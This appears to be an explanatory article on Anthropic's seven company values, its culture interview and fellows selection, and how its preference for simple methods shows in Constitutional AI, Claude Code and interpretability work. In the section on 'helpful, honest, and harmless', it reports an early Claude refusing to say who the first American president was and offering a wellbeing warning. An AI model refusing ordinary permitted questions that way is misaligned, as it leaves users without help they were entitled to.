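# Anthropic's company values and their role in its hiring, research and engineering

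## What the seven values say and how Anthropic's founders explain them

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that makes Claude, a family of AI models it sells mostly to businesses. Seven people who had left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded it in 2021. Two of the founders are siblings: Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also gives it a social purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that October to sell shares to the public, gives this purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The company has to balance that purpose against the financial interests of its stockholders and the interests of the people its conduct affects.

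Anthropic's careers page lists seven values for how its staff should make decisions and behave. The company trains Claude on a different document, which it calls a constitution. The last value concerns the company's mission, which is roughly that the world should come safely through the arrival of powerful AI.

### The seven values in order

The first value is "Act for the global good". On its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world* (November 2026 version), Anthropic asks staff to choose what will be best for humanity over the long run, and to be very bold in doing so. A researcher choosing between two projects could use this value to pick the one with wider effects over the one that would help next quarter's sales.

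The next value, "Hold light and shade", means that staff should keep in view both the benefits of AI, which Anthropic calls light, and the dangers, which it calls shade. This works best as a check on plans. If a product proposal covers the diseases a model might help cure but not the ways people might misuse it, a colleague can send it back as incomplete.

Under "Be good to our users", Anthropic asks for kindness and generosity, and treats going beyond the call of duty as the norm. By that standard, an engineer would keep helping a customer whose problem falls outside the contract. The company defines "users" broadly to include customers, policy-makers, its own employees (whom it calls "Ants") and anyone else its technology or actions affect.

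The fourth value is "Ignite a race to the top on safety". In such a race, one developer's safety practices push its competitors to match or exceed them. Anthropic wants to set the industry's standard and make others compete on it. Staff who invent a useful safety technique could take this as a reason to publish it, since rivals can't easily copy what they haven't seen. Anthropic adds that "the market agrees" about safety, a factual claim about customers that could turn out to be false.

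"Do the simple thing that works" means that staff should look for the simplest adequate solution, then improve it step by step, and care more about how much the work achieves than how clever it is. Anthropic says nobody should invent a spaceship when a bicycle will do, but adds that this is no excuse for haphazard work. For example, an engineer choosing between a short script and a new software framework would start with the script.

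"Be helpful, honest, and harmless" is about how colleagues treat each other. Anthropic describes itself as "high-trust, low-ego" and expects employees to speak kindly and directly, assume good intentions when they disagree, and repair relationships they have damaged. They should also do an urgent job themselves rather than wait for someone else to do it.

The last value is "Put the mission first". Anthropic says that a shared purpose lets people act quickly together instead of pursuing competing goals, and that every employee is personally responsible for the mission's success. When two teams' targets conflict, they should choose the option that serves the mission, even if one team gets a worse result on its own target.

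Three of the seven values are goals: acting for the global good, igniting a race to the top and putting the mission first. Doing the simple thing is a method, while being good to users and being helpful, honest and harmless are norms of conduct. Holding light and shade is a habit of attention that doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups, though it is probably closest to a method. These differences affect how easily people can tell whether the company follows a value. Colleagues can see every day whether someone is kind and direct, and an outsider can often judge whether a piece of engineering is simple. But people can see whether a company puts its mission first only when doing so requires a sacrifice.

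### What the wording leaves open

Anthropic defines "users" so broadly that the value is much less useful for settling disputes. The term covers both a customer who wants Claude to refuse fewer requests and a stranger whom one of those requests would harm. Anthropic asks staff to be good to both but doesn't say whose interests come first.

Only the mission value contains a rule for conflicts, which is that the mission is "the final arbiter in our decisions". But Anthropic doesn't define the mission in that paragraph. The nearest thing to a definition is under the first value, where the company writes of guiding the world safely through a technological revolution. Anthropic also doesn't say who decides what the mission requires when people disagree. Under this rule, staff put the mission first, but the corporation has a legal duty to balance three sets of interests. Directors who correctly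 balance those interests could therefore overrule an employee who correctly puts the mission first.

Suppose Anthropic has a new coding product ready that customers have wanted for months. A safety team asks for four more weeks to build a filter that would stop people from using the product in cyberattacks.

Being good to users supports both release and delay, because users include the waiting customers and the people whose computers an attacker would break into. The race to the top seems to favour delay, since shipping without the filter would hardly set a high standard, but it also gives some support to release, since rivals have little reason to copy a company that keeps losing customers. Acting for the global good favours delay if the possible damage is large and lasting, although someone arguing for release could quote the words "very bold". Light and shade covers both the benefits and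 the dangers but gives no way to weigh them. Being helpful, honest and harmless applies to the tone of the argument and favours neither side.

Doing the simple thing may be the most useful value here, because it suggests a third option of releasing on time with a crude filter that blocks a whole category of requests, then refining it later. But the safety team will dispute whether the crude filter works.

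The product manager and the safety team can both appeal to the mission. The product manager can argue that a successful Anthropic has more influence over how the industry develops, and the safety team can argue that a serious attack would harm people and discredit the company. Somebody with authority still has to choose. For its strongest models, Anthropic has a written rule that covers part of this choice, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which makes their development and release depend on tests and safeguards.

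### How the founders explain the values

The founders described how they want such arguments to go in *Building Anthropic*, a 2024 conversation among the seven of them that Anthropic published. One founder described a dysfunctional company where safety staff insist on one thing, product staff insist on another, and leaders who know less about the details than either group have to settle the dispute. The founder's alternative was for every employee to face the same trade-offs from the position of their own job. Another founder gave the example of Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's head of product, who would give safety reasons for not shipping a product yet, while a colleague named Vinay would ask how to do right by the business and finish it.

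If that account is accurate, it partly answers the worry about the undefined arbiter. The values don't have to settle an argument as long as the people arguing share a goal and believe that the others share it. This is why the founders talked so much about trust. One called the trust at the table a strategic advantage and was proudest of how well it had spread as the company grew. Others said that Anthropic had very little internal politics, which they put down to low ego, the interview process and the kind of person who joins. The founders also said that the product, research, policy, sales and safety teams should all work under "a single theory of change", rather than one part of the company causing damage and another repairing it.

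One of the founders conceded in passing that they see the company from an unusual position, and that position seriously limits this evidence. Seven friends who started a company together are badly placed to notice office politics, which people tend to hide from those at the top. The example of Krieger and Vinay is stronger evidence than the general praise because it describes behaviour that someone else could confirm or deny.

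Daniela Amodei gave the fullest explanation of light and shade in January 2026, in the investment firm Sixth Street's podcast interview *A Conversation with Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic*. She said some organisations are built around shade, including many security companies, whose business is to prevent something bad. Others are built around light and talk about the cures their technology will bring. Anthropic has to do both, she said, which is a very unusual orientation for a company and comes up in many of its decisions.

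When her interviewer asked whether Anthropic had ever thrown out a principle, Amodei said she didn't think so. She compared the company to a person who is recognisably the same after 20 years but has learned to live by the same values differently. Holding light and shade before Anthropic had a product, she said, looked very different from holding them when it serves the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. She gave no example of a decision that had changed as a result. The difference may be that a research group with no customers can be cautious with little effect on anyone else, while a company with more than 300,000 business customers disappoints some of them whenever it holds something back and exposes all of them when it makes a mistake. This is a guess, and a critic could read her remark as a polite description of commercial pressure.

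In the same interview, Amodei told Sixth Street that culture is partly what people say, but also what they do and which behaviours are "quietly rewarded" or go unrewarded. This is a harder test than the list of values sets. Anthropic often polls its employees about what the company is like to work for, and she said they repeatedly mention low politics, high integrity and being "kind but direct". Low politics means having the uncomfortable conversation with the colleague concerned instead of complaining to someone else. She admitted that decisions sometimes take longer as a result. She gave no figures from the polls and didn't discuss promotions or pay, where quiet rewards would show up.

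Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time*, reported remarks that the chief executive made on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. Amodei said that with 2,500 employees, he could no longer weigh in on every technical and product decision, so he spent "a third, maybe 40%" of his time making sure that the culture was good. His main way of doing this is a talk to the whole company every two weeks, called the DVQ, short for Dario Vision Quest. He at first resisted the name because it sounded psychedelic. He brings a document of three or four pages, speaks for about an hour on anything from product strategy to geopolitics, and answers questions. He also writes to staff on Slack through the week.

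A chief executive's time is scarce, so the time he spends on culture is better evidence that he takes it seriously than a paragraph on a website, even if the figure is his own rough estimate. It doesn't show what staff do differently as a result, and he is not the best person to report on that.

### Where the wording comes from

The present wording goes back at least to 1 June 2025, when it appeared on Anthropic's company page, *Making AI systems you can rely on*. The same seven paragraphs were on the careers page, *Join the team making AI safe*, on 3 July 2025. They were still on the company page on 24 June 2026 and on the careers page on 23 November 2026, and all four copies match word for word apart from the odd dash. The list may well be older than June 2025, and much of its vocabulary certainly is, since the founders were already using "race to the top" and "low ego" in 2024.

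The text around the list has changed slightly. In 2025 the careers page had the heading "What we value and how we act" and a short introduction, in which Anthropic stated that its values guide how staff work together and "the decisions we make". By November 2026 Anthropic had replaced the heading with one about "principles" and dropped the introduction, which contained the page's plainest claim that the values affect decisions. Not much should be read into this, because Anthropic had shortened most of the page, and the company page still carried the introduction in June 2026.

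Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, looked at copies of Anthropic's certificates of incorporation, which state its legal purpose. In the 2021 version, that purpose was to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions, up to 2024, refer instead to humanity's long-term benefit.

"Helpful, honest, and harmless" began as a description of AI assistants. Daniela Amodei used it in that sense in a February 2024 talk at Stanford University, Stanford eCorner's *‘Helpful, Honest, Harmless’ AI [Entire Talk]* (2024). She explained that the three qualities trade off against each other in a model. For example, someone who asked an early version of Claude who the first American president was could get a harmless but unhelpful response: a refusal, an expression of concern for their wellbeing and a link to a harm-prevention website. The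 right balance also depends on the use, so a tool for small children should lean towards harmlessness, while a model that screens violent or abusive material has to be able to read it.

Later in the talk the interviewer, Emily Ma, said the three words also described how Amodei ran the company and dealt with partners. Amodei seems to have added "Employees", and the two joked about whether the employees were harmless. By June 2025 the phrase was in Anthropic's list of values for staff, and in November 2026 Anthropic used it twice on one page, first for Claude and then for its people. When Anthropic applied the phrase to staff, it left out the idea of a trade-off. It asks them to be both kind and direct, as if the two never conflicted.

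### How far the company's own words go

Anthropic has kept the same seven paragraphs public for nearly a year and a half, and its founders say compatible things when they talk at length without a script. All this is decent evidence of what the company intends, but much weaker evidence of what it does. Stronger evidence of practice would be accounts, from people with no stake in the answer, of decisions where the company gave something up to follow a value.

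Dario Amodei told a podcast host that he can be "unfiltered" with staff, whereas speaking in public often requires defensiveness, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. This is a reason for caution about careers pages, interviews and share prospectuses, which are all public. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, saw this defensiveness in the company's filing for investors. He thought Anthropic wanted to claim a big mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, and that it played down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. On this reading, Anthropic adjusts its balance of light and shade to suit its audience.

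The chief executive's statements about his staff have differed in a similar way. On the podcast in February 2026, he said that everyone at Anthropic had faith that their colleagues were there for the right reason. In August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited an anonymous source familiar with the matter who said the chief executive had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. That worry bears directly on the culture interview every candidate takes. Both may be true of a company that was hiring quickly.

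## How the values are used to select employees and fellows

Anthropic tests candidates' values mainly in the culture interview, a non-technical conversation about their character and their reasons for applying. On its careers page, Anthropic doesn't mention this interview and tells applicants only that interviewers will ask what motivates them and what draws them to the work. It gives no feedback on interviews, so a candidate rejected over values may never learn why.

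The company's recruiters have been more open. In *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), an article by the venture capital firm SignalFire, Nick Lewis, who leads recruiting for Anthropic's commercial jobs, described a "universal culture interview" for every candidate. He said Anthropic was comfortable turning away even top-tier people who didn't connect with its mission and values. Employees need at least 30 days at the company and several stages of training before they can interview anyone. Thirty days is a short time to absorb a culture, but the company grew from seven people to 2,500 in five years, so it has few long-serving employees. Recruiters use Claude to draft interview plans and questions, but people make the hiring decisions.

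### The stages for employees

The fullest account of the stages is for software engineers. It comes from interviewing.io, which sells mock interviews and coaching and spoke to Anthropic engineers in 2026 for its guide *Anthropic's Interview Process & Questions*. The company earns money when candidates find the process daunting, so it may exaggerate the difficulty, but it has little reason to misreport the order of the stages.

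| Stage | Length | Where values come in |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter call | 30 minutes | Candidates explain why they want to work at Anthropic in particular |
| Coding challenge | 60 to 90 minutes | No reported test of values |
| Hiring manager call | 1 hour | Candidates defend the decisions and trade-offs in a past project |
| Two coding sessions and one on system design | 1 hour each | No reported test of values |
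| Company values session (the culture interview) | 1 hour | The whole session |
| References | Not stated | Referees describe how the candidate handled conflict and ethical friction |

According to interviewing.io, technically strong candidates fail Anthropic's recruiter call because they can't explain why they want to work there rather than at another AI company. The firm advises candidates to be ready to explain why the founders left OpenAI. It says they left because they believed safety mattered as much as making models bigger.

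It also says that, according to Anthropic's recruiters, the values session is where most candidates fail. This could mean that more than half the people who reach the session fail it, which would make the screening severe. It could also mean only that the session accounts for more failures than the other interviews do, in which case most people might still pass. Elsewhere in the guide, the firm writes only that "many" fail there.

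Interviewing.io reports that Anthropic makes hiring decisions by consensus, and that the hiring manager has the final say when there isn't one. If so, a manager with an urgent vacancy could in principle hire a brilliant candidate over a culture interviewer's objection.

### What the culture interview asks

Daniela Amodei told Sixth Street in January 2026 that Anthropic looks for mission alignment, integrity and collaboration in interviews, among other things she didn't want to give away. Mission alignment means candidates are there because they care about the company's public benefit mission. To judge integrity, interviewers want to hear about difficult decisions in which candidates stood up for their values, "whatever those are". Collaboration is the ability to work well with others, including on tough topics.

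The words "whatever those are" mean that the integrity test doesn't depend on what a candidate believes, but the mission test does. Someone who had given up a good job because they thought nobody should build powerful AI would have shown a lot of integrity, but would presumably fail on mission alignment.

Axios reported in August 2026 that a nominated employee conducts the interview and that, according to a former employee, Anthropic suggests questions without fully scripting them. This leaves room for a natural conversation, but some candidates may face a harder test than others.

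Anthropic hasn't published which interview questions test which values, so any matching is guesswork, though some of it is easy. One applicant told Axios they were asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. This is plainly a test of "Put the mission first", and a sensible one because it is about a sacrifice. But the sacrifice is hypothetical, and the question is about feelings. Someone who would be miserable about losing their savings might still vote for the decision, and could serve the mission better than a cheerful colleague who had never thought about it.

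Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. Interviewing.io lists similar prompts, such as a time when the candidate pushed back on something or changed their mind about a strongly held belief. These questions come closest to "Be helpful, honest, and harmless", which includes being direct and keeping egos low. Interviewers follow up by asking how the candidate felt at the time and feels now, and several people told Interviewing.io that the session was more like therapy than a job interview. The site also tells candidates to be ready to give honest feedback on Anthropic's mission. That would suit "Hold light and shade", since someone who sees only AI's benefits will have little criticism to offer. No reported question deals with the race to the top or with being good to users.

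Accounts conflict on when the stock question began. Two former employees told Axios that it wasn't previously part of the process, while posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, indicate that candidates were asked it in 2025. Daniela Amodei has said that Anthropic has had a culture interview "since day one". These accounts are compatible if Anthropic added the question to an existing interview after the two former employees had stopped following the process. The question's loose scripting also makes the date harder to establish, because some applicants remember being asked about a stock crash and others about safety trade-offs more generally that could reduce revenue.

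### How Anthropic selects fellows

The Anthropic Fellows Program funds people outside the company to do AI research for four months, with Anthropic researchers as mentors. Anthropic selects fellows differently from employees.

When it announced the first cohort, which was due to start in March 2025, Anthropic welcomed newcomers who could show exceptional technical ability and "a genuine commitment to / interest in" developing safe AI. That wording left room for people who were interested in safe AI but not committed to it. In the job description for the May and July 2026 cohorts, which was firmer, Anthropic looked for people who were motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI and would be interested in a full-time job at the company. The other criteria were mostly about technical background, speed and clear communication. Applicants would go through a reference check, technical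 assessments and interviews, and a research discussion. An outside partner, Constellation, managed the applications and interviews.

That job description doesn't mention the seven values or a culture interview, and no official page about the programme appears to state that Anthropic screens fellows on the values. An applicant who wants to reduce catastrophic risk shares part of the mission, but could still care very little about AI's benefits.

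Candidates' own accounts mostly fit the official stages. The exception is *I failed my Anthropic interview* (2025), in which a blogger called Fail. Learn. Repeat. described a longer process. It began with a 90-minute automated coding test and an hour of live coding. The final stage was to include a 15-minute research brainstorm, a five-hour take-home task and an hour-long culture session. Anthropic also asked the blogger's referees for written comments and then for a call. It ended the process after the brainstorm, so the blogger never reached the culture session and could not say what it involved.

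Anthropic seems to have dropped the culture session for fellows by September 2025, probably after the first cohort. In Glassdoor's *AI Safety Fellow Interview* (2025), a page of candidates' reviews, an applicant in London quoted an email listing the remaining rounds as two 55-minute coding exercises and a 15-minute brainstorm. In *AI Safety Fellow Interview Experience*, published by the interview-preparation company Exponent, a candidate described a similar final stage and thought Anthropic was hiring for thinking speed and "research taste". Neither mentioned a culture session, although the London applicant failed the first test and knew about the later rounds only from the email.

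The coding tests may check for one of the seven values, "Do the simple thing that works", without naming it. Another Glassdoor reviewer wrote in January 2025 that Anthropic's email had told them clean code didn't matter, only completion, correctness and speed. The blogger advised forgetting about clever algorithms. This is close to the value, although a timed test also rewards the haphazard work that the value warns against.

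Many fellows go on to jobs at Anthropic, but the published shares refer to different groups. In an earlier notice, Anthropic reported that over 40% of the first cohort had joined full-time. It had planned for 10 to 15 people in that cohort, so that was probably five to seven people. In the job description for the 2026 cohorts, "over 40%" was the share of fellows in previous cohorts who received an offer, some of whom may have declined. When it advertised the January 2027 cohort, Anthropic said that over 35% of past fellows had joined and that more than 200 people had taken part since early 2025. The 35% figure is the most useful because it counts people who took jobs and covers more cohorts.

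For those people, the fellowship was in effect a long trial. Over four months, a mentor can see how someone handles a failed experiment or a colleague's criticism, which should reveal more about integrity and collaboration than an hour of conversation. If Lewis is right that every candidate takes the culture interview, fellows who apply for staff jobs take it too.

### The argument over screening for values

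The case for screening follows from the founders' reliance on trust between people on opposite sides of a dispute. Seven friends can take that trust for granted, but in a company of 2,500, many people in a dispute will hardly know each other. If everyone has passed the same interview, a safety researcher has some reason to think that a product manager who wants to ship isn't just after the money. Some of the benefit comes from employees believing this about each other, so the interview could help even if it isn't very accurate.

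Screening could also protect the mission from the company's commercial success. Valuable shares attract people who would have ignored a small research group, and staff who came for the shares have a reason to resist a costly pause. Dario Amodei's reported doubts about newer employees' motives fit this worry, though Axios gave no example of what prompted them. If the report is accurate, it supports stricter screening, and Anthropic may have added the stock question for that reason. But since every candidate takes the culture interview, the employees he doubted had presumably passed it. Staff could also ask whether money motivates him. Axios noted that selling shares to the public should make him one of the world's richest people, although he has promised more than once to give away 80% of his fortune.

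One objection is that candidates can learn what to say. Axios, citing Bloomberg, reported that some spend thousands of dollars on private coaches or practice interviews with engineers at the leading AI firms. They are paying to prepare for the interviews in general, not specifically for the culture interview. Aline Lerner, who founded interviewing.io, told Bloomberg that spending a few thousand dollars makes sense if your salary then goes up by $200,000.

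In its free guide, Interviewing.io coaches candidates for the values session by telling them to read two of Dario Amodei's essays and Anthropic's statement of its views on safety, pick examples with real ethical weight, and be "skeptical, not a fanboy". It describes an unrehearsed answer as messy and personal, perhaps with a false start that the candidate corrects. The firm advises candidates to prepare the material and not the answers, but they could just as well use this description to rehearse an answer that sounds unrehearsed.

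A story about a real dilemma is harder to fake than a statement that you would accept a worthless stock, because an interviewer can probe the story's details and a former colleague may remember them. This is why the reference checks are probably the most valuable part of the screening, although candidates choose their own referees and will tend to pick friendly ones.

The stock question may also count against candid applicants. Axios quoted a Blind user who had admitted that they wouldn't be happy if the stock went to zero and that they wanted to do good "while building a sustaining business". The interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". If interviewers do mark such answers down, the people who pass will be those who would accept the loss and those willing to pretend they would.

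One anonymous candidate's impression doesn't establish a pattern, and interviewing.io reports that thoughtful disagreement is received better than agreement. Both accounts may be right. A candidate who disputes a point in one of Dario Amodei's essays shows independence, whereas one who cares a lot about the share price gives the interviewer reason to doubt their commitment to the mission. Anthropic can reasonably prefer people who would accept the loss, but it would then be selecting for agreement on the central point while welcoming disagreement on others.

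Hiring for shared values could leave the company with too few people who would notice if its central premise were wrong. Daniela Amodei told Sixth Street that early staff included political scientists, ethicists and biologists, and Anthropic says on its careers page that about half its technical staff had no previous experience of machine learning. These varied backgrounds don't guarantee varied opinions about whether a company worried about AI should be building it, because nearly everyone who takes the job has already decided that it should. Any employer with a strong purpose has this problem to some degree, but it matters more at Anthropic because the mission is supposed to settle disputes.

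### Whether the screening works

SignalFire's article with Lewis presented mission alignment as the main reason people stay at Anthropic. The 80% in its title came from the firm's *State of Tech Talent Report*, published two months earlier. SignalFire (2025) calculated that 80% of Anthropic employees hired at least two years before were still at the company at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. SignalFire took its dates from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and don't always keep up to date.

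The 80% retention rate covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. It therefore excludes the newer employees whose motives are in question. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautioned that small headcounts and short histories made retention at Anthropic and OpenAI difficult to assess. In the text of its next annual report, SignalFire (2026) gave no newer retention figure for Anthropic, but it found that the leading AI companies were becoming more like big technology firms in the mix of people they employ, especially in sales, marketing and design.

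Even a precise and current figure wouldn't isolate the effect of values. SignalFire's 2025 report offered several other explanations for Anthropic's success in attracting and keeping people: it was the hot new startup, it gave researchers autonomy and flexible working, and engineers liked using Claude. Employees also receive shares, which give them a financial reason to stay while they expect the price to rise, and this kind of data can't distinguish people who stay for the money from those who stay for the mission. Errors in LinkedIn profiles could easily account for Anthropic's lead over DeepMind, which is only two percentage points.

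Better evidence would have to come from Anthropic. The company doesn't appear to have published pass rates for the culture interview, figures on how often two interviewers agree about the same candidate, or any study comparing interview results with how people behaved after joining. Such a study would be difficult with employees, because Anthropic never sees how the people it rejected would have behaved. If fellows no longer sit a culture interview, Anthropic could avoid this problem by giving the interview to a new cohort after selecting it and hiding the results from the mentors. Four months later, it could compare the results with the mentors' ratings of each fellow's honesty and teamwork. A few cohorts might be enough to show whether the interview predicts those ratings.

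## "Do the simple thing that works" in research and engineering

Outsiders can check this value more easily than most of the others, because Anthropic publishes research and sells software that people can examine. Following it takes four steps: deciding what would count as success, trying the simplest method that could achieve it, measuring the result, and adding complexity only where the result falls short. Anthropic asks staff to take an empirical approach, start from the simplest solution and iterate, which covers most of these steps. It doesn't explain how they should decide that something "works", even though much of the procedure depends on that.

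The value fits how Anthropic describes its work to applicants. In job advertisements, it presents AI research as large-scale empirical science. Its careers page says that engineers do lots of research, researchers do lots of engineering, and every Anthropic paper has engineers among its authors, often as first author. This mix of roles gives people a practical reason to prefer simple methods, since whoever invents an elaborate one may also have to build and maintain it. The arrangement was once unusual. In a 2024 conversation published by Anthropic, the founders recalled a time when people assumed that only researchers could work on AI.

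### Constitutional AI

One founder recalled in that conversation that when Jared Kaplan, another founder, proposed writing a constitution for a language model to change all of its behaviour, the idea "sounded incredibly crazy at the time". The founder who replied, apparently Kaplan, said the first versions were quite complicated. The team reduced them to a multiple-choice question, which AI systems are good at answering, and a prompt telling the model what to look for. They could then simply write down the principles. "Simple things just work really, really well in AI," he said. This is close to the value's wording, although he didn't cite the value.

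At the time, developers trained assistants mainly by paying people to compare pairs of answers, and typically needed tens of thousands of these judgements. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, removed the human judgements about harm but kept 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. In the first phase of their method, a helpful model answered prompts designed to provoke harm, criticised its answers using a written principle and rewrote them. The researchers trained a new model on the rewritten answers. The second phase uses the multiple-choice question:

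1. The new model writes two answers to a prompt.
2. The researchers draw one of 16 principles at random. One asks which answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.
3. Another model, called the feedback model, receives the prompt, the principle and both answers as a question with options A and B. The researchers record the probability it gives to each option.
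4. They rescale the two probabilities to add up to 1, which gives a preference label.
5. They train a preference model on these labels and the human helpfulness data, then train the assistant to write answers that the preference model scores highly.

In an example with invented numbers, someone asks how to break into a neighbour's wifi. Answer A declines and explains why, while answer B gives instructions. The feedback model gives "A" a probability of 0.56 and "B" 0.14, with the rest spread over other words. Dividing both by their sum, 0.70, gives a label of 0.80 for A and 0.20 for B. In the usual formula for preference models, the probability that A is better is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. Training on this label therefore pushes d towards about 1.39. A label of 1 and 0 would push d ever higher, as if the feedback model had given B a probability of zero. Bai and colleagues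 found that graded labels gave much better results than all-or-nothing ones.

The researchers also added a complication where the simple version fell short. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities usually came out near 0 or 1, and the assistant learned to give more extreme responses. The researchers used a crude fix, limiting the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6, so 0.99 would become 0.6.

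Anthropic's researchers didn't always choose the simplest option. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" reports that asking a model to rewrite its response without first criticizing it made almost no difference to harmlessness in large models. The researchers kept the criticism step because it might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

In the main comparison, crowdworkers chatted with assistants of 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and chose between their answers. At a given level of helpfulness, the assistants trained with AI labels were less harmful than those trained with human labels. But the comparison was biased against the human labels because the instructions to workers had changed. When Anthropic collected those labels, it asked workers to choose the more harmless answer, and they often rewarded evasive replies. For the new comparison,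 it told workers to prefer an answer that engaged with the request if both were equally harmless. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that this change probably lowered the scores of the assistants trained with human labels.

Some of the improvement may therefore have come from asking for the right thing, regardless of who did the labelling. That still counts in favour of written principles, because rewriting a sentence takes much less work than collecting thousands of labels again. Also, only the part that Anthropic added was simple, and it depended on a large language model and an assistant already trained with human feedback.

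Anthropic still trains Claude on a constitution, but the 2022 experiments don't show how it does so now. Bai and colleagues said they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and they thought a larger group should redevelop them.

### Claude Code

Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, has a more explicit link to the value. Its creator, Boris Cherny, said in the Latent Space podcast interview *Claude Code* that Anthropic has a "product principle of do the simple thing first". The wording differs slightly from the careers page, but the idea is the same. He said that teams keep new projects small and scrappy, and that he wanted signs of demand before expanding Claude Code.

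Cherny began in September 2024 with a chat program in a terminal, a text window where programmers type commands. He told Y Combinator's podcast The Light Cone that he was trying to learn how to use Anthropic's programming interface, and that using a terminal meant he didn't have to design buttons and menus. About two days later he started giving the prototype to his team, and the next day he found a colleague already writing code with it. At the launch review late that year, Dario Amodei asked whether engineers were being forced to use it, because usage inside the company had risen so steeply. Cherny had expected the terminal to be only a starting point and was surprised that people still used it. He called its success an accident, so this is better evidence that quick experiments are worth trying than that anyone can predict which will last.

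Two features show the principle more directly. Long sessions can exceed the amount of text that Claude can take in at once. Cherny's team tried rewriting old records and cutting old messages, then settled on asking Claude to summarise the conversation. For memory, the team considered elaborate designs but shipped a text file that Claude reads automatically. In the first case, as with Constitutional AI, people tried complicated methods before the simple one, although under this value staff are supposed to try the simple one first. These examples are better evidence for simple results than for starting simple, and the teams may have learned from the complicated attempts what they could leave out.

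Cherny wrote planning mode, in which Claude proposes a plan and waits for approval before changing any code, in about 30 minutes on a Sunday night. He told The Light Cone that it only adds one sentence to the prompt, something like "Please don't code." Shortly before that interview, the programmer Ronacher (2025) had examined the feature in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* and found a prompt with four phases, recurring reminders not to edit anything, instructions for a plan file and a screen asking the user to approve the result. Cherny may have been describing the original version or just the main idea. Ronacher had still expected something more complicated, and was surprised that instructions alone stopped Claude from editing while the editing tools were still available. Anthropic warns users that planning adds overhead and suggests skipping it if they could describe the change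 in one sentence.

Cherny's main argument for simplicity is specific to AI. He estimated that extra software around a model might improve its performance by 10% to 20%, but that the next model usually wipes out the gain. Engineers can either build the extra software and later throw it away, or wait for the next model. His team has a framed copy of *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Cherny summarised its point as a more general model always beating a more specific one. His argument is a good reason to avoid elaborate workarounds when models are improving quickly, but a much weaker reason to put off a safeguard that users need now.

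Simplifying sometimes failed. When Cherny tried replacing the full output of commands with summaries, Anthropic's employees "revolted" within a day. Later the team hid the details of which files Claude was reading. They tested this on themselves for a month before releasing it, but users on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, objected. The team added a setting that restored the details, then had to keep revising it.

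This second failure shows the limits of Anthropic's usual test. According to Willison (2026), who interviewed two members of the Claude Code team, Anthropic gives features to employees first and releases them to customers only if employees keep using them. The hidden details had passed a month of this testing, but employees are probably more used to Claude's habits and readier to trust it than most customers.

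### Simple agents and the wider case for simplicity

Anthropic gives customers similar advice about agents, which are systems where a model decides which steps to take and which tools to use. *Building effective agents*, by Anthropic employees Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, recommends starting with a single call to a model, with relevant documents and examples supplied. If that isn't enough, developers can try a workflow, a sequence of calls that follows a path fixed in code. They should use an agent only when nobody can predict the steps, because agents cost more and their errors can compound. The article doesn't mention the company value, but its rule that developers should add complexity "only when it demonstrably improves outcomes" is a good short statement of it.

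They also described a small fix for their coding agent, which made mistakes with file locations after moving to a different folder. They required it to give each file's full path, and the errors stopped. In other cases they recommended more complexity. For example, having one model answer a user while another screens the request for inappropriate content tends to work better than asking one model to do both.

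The advice partly suits Anthropic's business, since it encourages developers to use models directly rather than through other companies' frameworks. But a developer who replaces an agent with a single model call will usually pay Anthropic less.

Few of the outside commentators who favour simplicity mention the value. Latent Space's hosts did, praising Claude Code's small building blocks as an example of Anthropic's principle and comparing them to Unix's design. Willison called the warning against complex agents sensible when it came out in December 2024, but was judging the advice, not the company's culture. Ronacher argued that extra modes and screens take away some of the appeal of simply talking to a model, though Ronacher had originally avoided planning mode because it kept asking for approval, and had got used to keeping plans in an ordinary file that is easy to read and edit.

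### The return to neurons

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. Neurons, the small units that make up much of the network, are the obvious place to start, but early researchers found some that seemed to do several unrelated jobs. The best-known example, from a network that classified pictures, reacted to cats' faces but also to car bonnets and grilles. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers concluded that neurons were the wrong unit to study. They trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the model's activity as a set of more understandable features. By 2025 they were also tracing how features interact to produce an answer.

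Shone and Dunlap (2026) reconsidered the simpler approach in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which Shone worked on through the Anthropic Fellows Program. Earlier researchers had mostly studied what makes a neuron fire, but Shone and Dunlap also studied its effect on the model's output. One neuron in Llama, an open model from Meta, fires for questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper).

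Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off or moved their outputs to other layers of the network to test three objections to studying neurons. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases, and that its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

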